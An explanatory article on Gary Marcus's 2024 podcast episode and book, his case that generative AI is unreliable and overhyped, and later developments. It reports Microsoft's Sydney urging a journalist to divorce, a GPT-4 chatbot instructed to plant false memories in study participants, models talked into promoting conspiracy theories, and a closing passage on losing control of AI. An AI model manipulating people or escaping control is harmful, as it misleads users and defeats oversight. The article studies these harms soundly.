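# Gary Marcus on Your Undivided Attention: "We Have to Get It Right" (2024)

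## The episode, its speakers and the book

*We Have to Get It Right* is a podcast episode in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends his scepticism about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and discusses what society should do about it. The Center for Humane Technology released the episode, which runs just under 42 minutes, on 26 September 2024 in its series Your Undivided Attention. Daniel Barcay, the Center's executive director, interviews Marcus. The occasion was Marcus's new book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, which had come out nine days earlier.

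Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, in 2018 to press for ethics in consumer technology. It blames the industry for harms including internet addiction, poor mental health and political polarisation, and uses the podcast to bring that argument to a general audience. So Marcus was talking to people who already thought that technology companies take too little care over the consequences of their products, although the Center presents his technical scepticism as one side of an open dispute.

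Marcus makes three claims. The first is that generative AI is oversold and its rapid improvement will soon flatten out. The second is that the AI people already use is dangerous anyway. The third is that society must control how companies deploy it, mainly through government regulation. According to the Center's summary, his main point is that society is "woefully unprepared" for the risks of existing AI, however quickly the technology advances. The second and third claims therefore don't depend on the first. Even if progress had stopped right after the episode, people would still have had to deal with fabricated videos and voice-cloning scams. A listener can disagree with Marcus about where the technology is heading and still accept most of what he asks of governments.

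In the show notes the Center for Humane Technology links to the book and to four other things:

- a report on a deepfake (fabricated or altered audio, image or video that passes for a recording of something real) of the head of India's National Stock Exchange
- a report on a deepfake of an explosion near the Pentagon
- a study of AI and false memories, which Marcus cited
- footage of the Senate hearing at which Marcus testified beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT

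The Center also recommends three other episodes of the series: one with William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on the right to warn the public; one on deepfakes that starts from Taylor Swift's case; and one with Joy Buolamwini on the harms of AI. Everything on the list concerns harm or politics, and the Center gives no source for the forecast that progress will flatten. It also corrects Marcus's figure for the reliability of GPS, which he had put at 98%, while the federal government's standard is 95%. The episode comes without a transcript, so this account of Marcus's reasoning relies on the show notes, the book and its reviews, and his other interviews and essays.

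### What the technology does

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large collections of data. Those that write text are mostly large language models, which are neural networks, programs made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train a language model by showing it enormous amounts of text and adjusting the connections until its predictions of how a passage continues fit the examples. To answer a question, the model computes which words, or parts of words, are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Marcus called such tools "autocomplete on steroids" in *Is ChatGPT all it's cracked up to be?*, a GZERO Media podcast interview.

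That procedure doesn't require the model to check a sentence against a record of facts before producing it, so it can produce a false statement as if it were fact. This is usually called a hallucination. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024), an interview from the week of the book's publication, Marcus told Justin Hendrix that a chatbot had falsely stated that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. By his account, the system breaks its training material into small pieces and recombines them in statistically probable ways, but loses the information about where the pieces came from. It can then merge a sentence about Marcus with one about somebody else's chicken into a false sentence that reads as fluently as a true one.

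Even the people who build these systems cannot explain in detail why they give a particular answer. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus (2024) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot for rhymes with the word "some" and getting a line that ended in "hillside." He writes that engineers know how to build such systems but not what they will do at any particular moment. He also calls the progress in image generation astonishing and names computer programming as probably the biggest practical success so far, though he cautions about the quality and security of the resulting code.

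The industry improves models mainly by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger networks. Marcus grants that there was a big advance between 2020 and 2022, but he disputes the belief that scaling will keep improving models until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He told Hendrix that about $50 billion had probably been spent on that idea over the previous two years.

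### From children's verbs to chatbots

Marcus was born in Baltimore in 1970. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, on how children learn the English past tense. Small children say "goed" and "breaked." They are unlikely to have learned these words from adults, so the mistakes are a clue to what goes on in the child's head. One explanation is that the child has a rule, add *-ed*, and uses it whenever they don't remember "went" in time. A rival explanation is that the child has no such rule, and that a single neural network learns the patterns of many verbs, regular and irregular, and produces "goed" as a by-product of their statistics. The dissertation was therefore also about neural networks, the forerunners of today's chatbots, and how their learning differs from that of people.

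A few years later, in 1998, he tested such networks on something much simpler than verbs. He trained small networks on the identity function, *f*(*x*) = *x*, which returns the number it is given. The training numbers were all even and written in binary. The networks handled some even numbers they had not seen before but failed systematically on odd numbers. He described the experiment to Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

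The binary digits show why the network failed. Written with four digits, 6 is 0110 and 7 is 0111. Every even number ends in 0, so the last digit of the correct answer was always 0 during training, and a network could get everything right by copying the first three digits and writing 0 at the end. Given a 7, that network returns a 6. The training examples didn't rule this out, because "repeat the number" and "repeat the number but end in 0" fit the even numbers equally well, though a person would nearly always settle on the first. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation, filling in between examples they have seen, and poor at extrapolation, going beyond them. He told Hoffmann, in terms that philosophers use, that a network learns something like the list of even numbers but never what "even" means.

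It is unclear how much this result applies to chatbots. The networks of 1998 had a single layer of units between input and output, while a modern language model has many layers and has trained on a large part of the internet, so far fewer questions fall outside its examples. Marcus thinks larger models still have this weakness. The experiment alone cannot establish that, but it explains why ChatGPT's fluency did not impress him when it arrived. He had watched for over twenty years as networks did well near their training data and badly away from it.

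His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) developed the finding into a theory of the mind. In it, Marcus argued against the idea that the mind is one largely undifferentiated neural network, and for combining neural networks with symbol manipulation. In AI, the symbol-manipulating approach is called symbolic AI, and it uses explicit rules, facts and logical steps, as ordinary computer programs do. Marcus still favours systems that combine the two, which are called neurosymbolic. He says he predicted hallucinations in the book.

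He has built AI as well as criticised it. In the mid-2010s he founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in December 2016. Marcus briefly ran Uber's AI work and left in March 2017. Two years later he started a robotics company, Robust.AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He is now professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. The Center mentions in the show notes that people have called him AI's loudest critic. In *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), a PBS News television interview from September 2026, he still argued that companies cannot be left to police themselves. A month later, in the newsletter entry *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) described the list of the technology's harms, which now included a wave of computer break-ins, as "quite serious."

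### The mood of September 2024

The Center introduced the episode by describing a confusing time, when some people said AI was quickly on its way to outperforming most humans and others said its progress was about to stall.

Several developments encouraged the first view. Elon Musk had said that AGI would exist by the end of 2025. Marcus bet him a million dollars that it wouldn't, and a friend of Marcus's raised the offer to ten million, but by Marcus's account Musk never replied. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese technology investor, was talking about machines far smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a billion dollars for a new company with no public results. Believers in scaling had a better argument than these boasts. They pointed to scaling laws, which are measured patterns showing that models improve predictably as data and computing power grow, and saw no reason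 for the improvement to stop.

Marcus told Hendrix that OpenAI had trained its best-known model, GPT-4, in August 2022, and that nothing in the two years since had significantly solved its problems with reasoning or hallucination. In the book he quotes industry insiders who had told the news site The Information that people "got overexcited" the year before and that business customers were struggling to see the value. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips for training large models, had slipped as investors asked where the profits would come from. When Marcus spoke to Hoffmann later that autumn, several others in the field had also begun talking about diminishing returns, and he noted with some satisfaction that he had been using the phrase since his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall."

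None of this could settle the matter. Two years without a fix is weak evidence that no fix is coming, and a fall in a share price reflects what investors expect to earn rather than what a model will be able to do.

### *Taming Silicon Valley*

Marcus came on the podcast because of his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, a paperback of about 240 pages that MIT Press published on 17 September 2024. The publisher describes it as both a primer and "a book of activism," and compares it to Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* and Abbie Hoffman's *Steal This Book*. This description shows that the book is meant for citizens with no technical training who might be moved to act.

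Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* has three parts, which the reader Matt Berkowitz outlined in an October 2024 review on Goodreads. The first explains how generative AI works and why it goes wrong, and sets out a dozen risks, from disinformation and crime to discrimination and environmental cost. The second describes how tech companies overpromise, play down the dangers and lobby against regulation, much as tobacco firms once did. The third proposes remedies in short chapters, including data rights, privacy, transparency, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes) and independent oversight. An epilogue covers what individuals can do. So most of the book is about harms, companies and law, and comparatively little is about whether scaling will work.

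Marcus had not always written like this. He told Hendrix that for a long time his work was just about the science, and that he was fond of gadgets and generally well disposed towards the industry. He dates the change to the success of ChatGPT in November 2022, and illustrates it with two Microsoft chatbots. The company released Tay in 2016 and took it down within hours, after users got it to repeat Nazi slogans. Some years later, its chatbot Sydney declared its love to a *New York Times* journalist and urged him to get a divorce. This time Microsoft patched the product and carried on. Marcus says that in between, the companies had seen how much money they might make. Two incidents at one firm illustrate his view that commercial pressure undid the industry's caution, but they don't prove it. He thinks only public pressure will restore that caution, and he wants his readers to apply it.

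Reviewers mostly liked *Taming Silicon Valley*. It made the *New Yorker*'s list of the best books of 2024, according to its distributor, Penguin Random House. *Kirkus Reviews* gave it a star but remarked that some of the proposals sounded "more hopeful than realistic." The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer found Marcus shrewd and level-headed, and preferred his more ambitious policies to what the magazine called the usual calls for privacy and for paying artists.

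The sharpest attack came in the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, by Michael Rosen, a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Rosen considers the book one-sided and thinks Marcus blames software for the faults of the people who program it. His best example is Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of black American founding fathers. Marcus took the pictures as a sign that nobody knows how to make reliable guardrails. Rosen replies that Google had simply chosen bad guardrails, and corrected them. Both can be right, since a company that can't predict how its instructions will affect a model has a reliability problem as well as poor judgement. Rosen would rather trust standards written by the industry than any new government agency.

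Jeremy Ray Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, a review for the online magazine The Arts Fuse, makes nearly the opposite criticism. He finds Marcus's remedies attractive on paper but expects that in practice they would serve those who already hold power. He also doubts that the public is willing to fight for them. People download pirated software and give up their privacy without much complaint, so he sees little reason for them to rise up over training data. This is a problem for the book, because its whole plan depends on public pressure, and Marcus seems to know it. "I'm not super optimistic," he told Hendrix, adding that he had not written the book on the assumption that he would win.

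## Why Marcus calls generative AI unreliable and oversold

Marcus doesn't dispute that language models can do a great many things. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus* he called them arguably the most versatile AI technique ever developed, and also the least reliable one ever to go mainstream. His argument that they are unreliable, and that the industry oversells them, goes roughly like this:

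1. A language model approximates the statistical patterns of human language.
2. An approximation works near the examples it came from and breaks down on unfamiliar problems.
3. The same process produces true statements and false ones, so engineers can't remove only the false ones.
4. Scaling changes none of this.
5. The industry therefore promises more than its products can deliver.

### Approximation without understanding

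Marcus told Hoffmann that language models are extremely good at approximating the way people use language. But he thinks approximating a function is not the same as learning it. Someone who has seen thousands of solved multiplications can often make a plausible guess at a new one, while someone who knows the method gets it right whatever the numbers are. The small networks Marcus trained in 1998, which could not copy odd numbers, only approximated, and in 2024 he thought the far larger models behind chatbots still did the same.

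Marcus's favourite example that year was a river-crossing puzzle. In the familiar version, people have to get a goat and some cabbage over a river without leaving the two alone together. Chatbots could solve it because the internet is full of such puzzles. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent Marcus a version without that constraint, in which a man and a woman with a boat need to cross a river. Marcus told Hendrix that the chatbot had the man cross with the boat, leave it there, swim back, somehow recover the boat and then take the woman over. Marcus's ten-year-old daughter solved the puzzle by putting them both in the boat.

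The chatbot's answer repeats the back-and-forth of the well-known solution even though there is no goat to make it necessary, as you would expect from a system that matches patterns. But the answer came from a 2024 model, and one silly answer doesn't show how often such answers occur. A paper that six Apple researchers published that October gives Marcus better support. By his account, they too found that models work well close to their training data and break down far from it.

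A chatbot of the same period invented a pet chicken named Henrietta for Marcus, which illustrates a different problem. In the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 487*, he contrasted hallucinations with ordinary bugs. If a programmer types "less than" instead of "greater than", somebody can correct that line without touching the rest of the program. A language model has no such line to correct, because it produced the sentence about Henrietta the same way it produces true sentences. So, Marcus said, "the only way you can kill hallucinations is to not run the system." This is a good reason to expect some errors from a model working alone, but it doesn't establish how often they occur, and a model that is wrong once in ten thousand answers would be a very different product from one that is wrong once in ten.

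Marcus's main evidence that scaling wouldn't fix these faults was that two years of heavy spending hadn't. He also compared the industry to the geneticists of the 1920s, who tried to work out which protein carried heredity when the answer was DNA, which isn't a protein. Their mistake shows that a whole field can bet on the wrong idea, but it doesn't establish that the AI industry has done so. He predicted that in five years, which would be 2029, people would look back and ask "What were they thinking?"

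Marcus told Hendrix that Silicon Valley had learned that nobody holds it to its promises. Elon Musk, for example, had announced a fleet of a million driverless cars by the end of 2020. The fleet still didn't exist in late 2024, and few people held it against him. Marcus thinks companies can now raise their value with such promises whether or not they deliver the product.

### Two systems of thought

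To explain what the models lack, Marcus uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 and System 2 thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as in recognising a face, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, as in working through a tax form. Marcus compares language models to System 1 and symbolic AI to System 2. As an example, he cites Galactica, a chatbot that Meta released shortly before ChatGPT, which produced a story in which Elon Musk died in a car crash in March 2018. He says a better system would check that claim against the overwhelming evidence that Musk is alive, such as his daily posts on Twitter.

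Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. Neural networks learn well from large amounts of data but reason poorly, while symbolic programs reason fairly well but learn poorly from such data, so he finds it "screamingly obvious" that somebody should combine them. He counts AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning protein program from Google's DeepMind, as an existing example. But he told Hoffmann that a hybrid might only get "part of the way there," and that AI would still need to be able to observe something and build a structured picture of how it works.

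The analogy with Kahneman supports this remedy less than Marcus suggests. Both of Kahneman's systems run on neurons in the same brain, so the distinction gives no reason to think slow reasoning needs a separate component made of explicit rules. A neural network might learn to reason slowly by itself or hand the slow part to another program, and only the second would be the kind of system Marcus has in mind.

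### How small error rates add up

Reliability here means the share of attempts in which a system does a task correctly. How high it needs to be depends a good deal on the length of the task. The following figures are an illustration and don't come from Marcus. Suppose an AI assistant has to complete 20 steps to book a business trip, each step succeeds 95% of the time, the steps are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the trip. The chance that everything goes right is

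0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so nearly two trips in three go wrong. At 99% per step the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This is why a system that seems excellent in a short demonstration can be useless for a long job.

This is also why a few percentage points matter. The Center for Humane Technology corrected Marcus's GPS figure from 98% to the federal standard of 95%. At 98%, 20 independent steps would all succeed about 67% of the time, nearly twice as often as at 95%.

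A good objection to this sort of arithmetic is that it assumes the steps are independent and every mistake is final. A system that can check and repair its own work breaks both assumptions, because a later step can find and undo an earlier error. If the assistant reviews each step, catches nine mistakes in ten and retries those steps once, each step fails less than 1% of the time. The whole trip then succeeds about 86% of the time, even though the assistant is no better at getting each step right on the first try.

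All of this depends on how well the work is checked. An assistant that has misunderstood where the traveller wants to go will make 20 wrong bookings and approve them all. If the same model does the work and reviews it, it may overlook the mistakes it tends to make, and then the review adds little. Marcus's case for symbolic AI is strongest here, because a separate program with explicit rules is less likely to miss the same mistakes.

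### The forecast of a plateau

In its short description of the episode, the Center for Humane Technology writes that Marcus "predicts AI's exponential curve will soon flatten out." The Center's paraphrase gives no date or measure, but the curve has not flattened in the more than two years since.

One measure of AI progress is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set. Later models have scored far higher. These scores can't show whether progress is exponential, because they are capped at 100%, but they would look quite different if progress had plateaued.

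Marcus's narrower claim, which he has long made, is that scaling alone wouldn't produce AGI. This claim holds up better because test scores don't measure how much of the improvement came from scaling. Marcus would also have chosen a different test from Humanity's Last Exam. Since 2014 he has proposed that an AI should watch a new film and explain why the characters act as they do and why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be impressed by a system that could do that reliably.

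### The mathematics of late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by comparing the primes to a lottery in which every whole number *x* has an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. The true number of primes up to *n* stays very close to what that lottery would give, and the difference never grows much beyond √*n*. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecast on the site Metaculus was the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement.

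Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within about a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it and several independent checking programs had accepted it. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), users and developers of Lean said they were fully confident that the proof was correct.

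Two days after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that many people were misreading it. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The pair had also relied on Lean, which Marcus classes as symbolic AI, and on mathlib, a Lean library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or even thousands of people built over several years. Medicine has no such library, and he presumes that mathlib is of little use in biology, business or robotics. He found the 250,000-page proof inelegant and had heard of no new techniques in it. The result reminded him of 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the world went on much as before.

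Some of this was out of date within days. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, or about 1,100 pages if the page count shrank in proportion. Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, does describe new ideas. Alpöge had found a promising combination of two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He credits Claude with one choice in the argument that he expected to astonish fellow mathematicians.

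Marcus is right that this proof was joint work, but it doesn't follow that a model needs a brilliant partner to do new mathematics, and there was already evidence against that when he wrote. In early October OpenAI had released 722 papers by an unreleased model, in 372 groups, after giving it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to the company's account as reported in Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. That rate is astonishing for open research problems, and it shows that a model can be extremely capable and still fail most of the time.

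Another case, involving the invariant subspace problem, followed on 2 December. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on such a space, roughly a well-behaved rule for moving its points, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the argument that the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that its auditors rebuilt the formal version and that it passed three separate proof checkers. The people involved mostly checked and edited, which is much less than Alpöge did.

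Marcus's point about Lean is stronger. Aaronson observed in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. This fits the design Marcus has recommended since 2001, in which a neural network proposes and a program with explicit rules decides what is valid. A perfect checker also makes a low success rate tolerable in mathematics, since anyone can discard the failed attempts. But the theory risks becoming too easy to confirm. Claude found the ideas, and Lean only accepted or rejected the finished steps. If every language model that uses an ordinary program counts as neurosymbolic, then most AI products do, and their success is no longer an argument against the companies that build ever larger networks.

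The most important part of the disagreement is whether the success will carry over to other fields. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test," including the improvement of AI itself. Marcus thinks such tests are hard to find outside mathematics. They agree about the mechanism but differ over how much of the world resembles mathematics. A legal negotiation hardly resembles it at all. Software does in part, because programmers can run tests, although these find only the errors that somebody thought to test for.

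The comparison with Deep Blue seems weak, however, because IBM's machine could only play chess, whereas people use Claude for many kinds of work. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, complains that sceptics are moving the goalposts faster than ever. He was responding to a colleague who denied that AI could be creative, and it would be unfair to apply his complaint to Marcus without qualification, since Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. But that same year Marcus told Hoffmann that generative AI didn't work for the type of formal reasoning that chess requires, and few readers of that interview would have expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved two years later.

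### The dispute over profits

Investors hardly reacted to the proof. Marcus quotes Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind: "Solving an old pure math problem does not immediately widen Anthropic's operating margins." Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a bad business, which is a separate claim from the forecast of a plateau.

He gives two reasons. The first is that companies that can't eliminate hallucinations will sell less. The second, which would apply even to excellent models, is that the companies use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead for long, and they will cut prices until little profit is left. Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that this prediction has come true. Prices have fallen, while the Claude 5.5 family alone reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the data-centre companies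 Nscale and CoreWeave have never been demonstrably profitable, except for one quarter when Anthropic received what he calls heavy subsidies from Musk.

He also points to falling share prices. By mid-November, Nvidia had lost 29% in six months, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave 54%, which looked to him like a bubble popping. He admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The fall is poor evidence about the technology, because Marcus himself attributes it to a change of leadership at Nvidia and the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, neither of which involved hallucinations. Even after the fall, he thought Anthropic might be worth $1.5 trillion at its initial public offering.

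Marcus cites many studies that found customers got no return on their investment in AI, and firms that rehired people after boasting of what it could do. A firm that rehires staff has learned that it cut too many jobs, but it may still find the technology useful. Marcus concedes there is an argument that things are improving, but he doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars investors are putting in.

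The data-centre companies look more exposed than their customers. Marcus said Nvidia was effectively subsidising some of them, and he thought its interim chief executive was less likely to keep making such large bets. That danger may have eased, since Mowshowitz reports that the previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, was back in the job before the end of November. Railways and factories also cost money before they earn any, so a lack of profits alone doesn't show whether an investment is sound or reckless. Present evidence favours Marcus's argument about profits, but not about timing. But in a price war the benefit of a technology goes to its customers, who may gain a good deal even if the companies that sell it lose money.

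## How an unreliable technology can still be dangerous

Marcus thinks chatbots are unreliable and overhyped, but he can consistently warn that they are dangerous too. The harm a machine does depends on who believes it, who uses it and what it has access to, as well as on its intelligence. Hype can add to the danger, because people who have heard that a system is nearly human will trust it with more than it can handle. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) recalls that he began comparing such systems to bulls in a china shop four years earlier: "powerful, but reckless and difficult to control."

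Harm can come about in at least three ways:

- misplaced trust, when people act on an output that is wrong
- misuse, when somebody deceives or robs others with an output that only has to be convincing
- loss of control, when a system does something its operators didn't want

Marcus gave CTech (2023) examples of misplaced trust and misuse. He predicted that people would take the wrong medicine on a chatbot's advice and that criminals would use deepfakes of supposed kidnap victims to extort money from their families. Neither requires a highly capable system. Misplaced trust may be worst when a system is fairly good, because everybody learns to check a system that gets half its answers wrong, but most people stop checking one that gets one in a hundred wrong. Loss of control, however, requires a system that can carry out a plan of its own.

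### Two deepfakes

Both deepfakes in the Center for Humane Technology's show notes are cases of misuse. In April 2024 the National Stock Exchange of India warned investors about clips in which its chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, appeared to recommend stocks. The clips imitated his face and voice and carried the exchange's logo, the Deccan Herald reported. The fakes evidently continued, because the exchange repeated the warning on 10 June. It reminded investors that its employees may not recommend shares and said it was asking the platforms to take the clips down, according to press coverage collected by the exchange, NSE (2024). The warnings give no figure for investors' losses, so it is hard to say how much damage the clips did.

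A fraud like this can succeed with very unreliable technology. Suppose a fraudster shows a clip to a million people and one in 10,000 sends $500. The clip fails 99.99% of the time and still brings in $50,000. An assistant that failed that often would be useless for booking a business trip, but the fraudster can tolerate the failures because showing the clip to people who aren't fooled costs almost nothing. According to the podcast Marcus made with Aventine, the cost of creating misinformation "has basically gone to zero."

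The other deepfake was a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that never happened. It spread on Twitter on the morning of 22 May 2023. Experts saw signs of AI in the picture, but outlets including the Russian state-backed RT passed it on, according to a fact check in the Dumas Clarion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dipped by about 0.3%. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) calls this possibly the first case of an AI-generated image moving the market.

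Marcus said on the Aventine podcast that the market "nosedived" for a few minutes, but the index fell only 0.26% within four minutes of a prominent user posting the fake picture of the Pentagon. The timing suggests a link, but share prices also move that much for other reasons, and Snopes writes only that the picture may have caused the dip. The picture did little harm because anyone in Arlington could see that the Pentagon wasn't on fire. A fake about something harder to check, such as a bank's solvency, could do more damage before anybody disproved it.

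### Chatbots and false memories

The Center links to a study of AI and false memories without giving its title. It is almost certainly *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), an experiment by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues that came out a month before the episode. One of the researchers, Elizabeth Loftus, has studied since the 1970s how leading questions distort witnesses' memories.

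In the experiment, 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery and then played Pac-Man for a couple of minutes. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The control group skipped the questioning. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One, for example, was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. One group answered in a written survey, and another typed answers to a chatbot that followed a script. The last group talked to a generative chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details.

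When a participant agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and speculated about what the camera might have recorded. Another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

All four groups then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. This is how many of the five false details the average participant "remembered":

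| Questioning | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The study's best-known figure, 36.4%, is 1.82 divided by five. It is the share of false details that became false memories, not the share of people who were fooled, although the paper describes it that way in one place. On the first day, the generative chatbot's group had more than three times as many false memories as the control group. A week later it had less than twice as many, because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled while the chatbot group's had hardly changed. But the chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

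The study doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot plants false memories, since this one was instructed to mislead. The researchers also used only one video, and their witnesses had no stake in the case. The survey and the scripted chatbot showed no statistically significant difference on the first day, so merely being questioned by a machine may not matter much. The constant agreement seems to do the damage, and earlier studies had found that confirming feedback strengthens false memories. Still, the experiment supports Marcus on the main point, because a model far weaker than today's was enough to plant false memories.

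There seems to be no direct replication, but two later studies bear on the result. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested a chatbot designed to question witnesses systematically and found that it helped people remember more in a later interview. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model could increase belief in the theory, but the experiments did not measure memory. So the same kind of technology can improve or spoil a witness's memory, depending largely on the instructions its deployers give it.

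### The factory and the river

Those people don't necessarily bear the consequences. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than a product's maker and buyer a negative externality. Marcus's example to Hendrix was the old factories that dumped their chemicals in the water and left society to deal with them. A factory that dumps its waste can charge less than one that cleans it and take its customers, because its prices leave out the damage to people downstream. Marcus thinks AI companies are in the same position. A company that spends another year making its chatbot safer gives its competitors that year to get ahead, while the victims of voice-cloning scams bear the losses when companies rush.

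In hiring, for example, an employer buys software to sort job applications and the vendor gets paid, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects loses a chance at the job. Marcus gave the example of someone who mentions ballet on an application for a programming job. Few programmers have been ballet dancers, so a system that learned from past records may mark the applicant down. He told Hendrix that such discrimination was "almost certain", but he was inferring this mainly from how the systems work. He also cited a study in which chatbots responded differently to African American English.

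Human recruiters discriminate too, so it's fair to compare the software with the recruiter it replaces. But if many employers buy the same software, it can reject the same person at all of them. This harm is also harder to trace than pollution in a river, which a chemist can test for, because rejected applicants usually never learn why they were rejected.

Marcus's other example is creative work. Companies trained their models on novels, songs and pictures, mostly without paying the people who made them. As Marcus paraphrases it, OpenAI told the House of Lords that it couldn't build its software otherwise. He replies that it could buy licences, and concedes that companies had started to buy some. He and a co-author also found that image generators would copy without being asked to, drawing Nintendo's Mario when the request was only for an Italian plumber. Most users would recognise Mario,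 but they might not realise that an image copied the style of a little-known photographer, who could sue them for using it.

This is more like taking raw materials without paying for them than like dumping waste in the river. Whether the companies owe anything depends on copyright law and on whether training a model resembles a person's reading. The comparison with pollution can't settle either question, and it leaves out the benefits to outsiders. A medical discovery made with AI would help patients who have never used a chatbot. Such benefits still wouldn't entitle the companies to harm others, just as making medicine doesn't entitle a factory to poison the river.

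### Is extinction a distraction?

In 2024 Marcus told Hendrix that he couldn't rule out "Terminator-like scenarios" in which AI takes over the world, but that they weren't pressing. He thought companies brought them up to distract people from harms the companies didn't know how to fix. He singled out Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. By Marcus's account, Amodei had said that AGI might kill everyone within three years and had done nothing to slow the race towards it.

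He had been sceptical about extinction for some time. "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," he told an interviewer in the Taipei Times (2023). In that interview he described a different disaster, which also appears in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. People use AI to cause mayhem and manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates, possibly to nuclear war. The AI doesn't have to be very clever for this to happen, because most of the danger comes from people.

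Others think that highly capable AI is by far the greater threat. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Its author thinks extinction could be more likely than not and wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. The conclusion is hard to resist if the probability is anywhere near that high, but if it is tiny, the same reasoning would let any sufficiently terrible scenario take priority over harms that are already happening.

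Last September several people inside the industry said publicly that the probability wasn't tiny. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI do what people intend (alignment), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it irreversibly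 and very soon.

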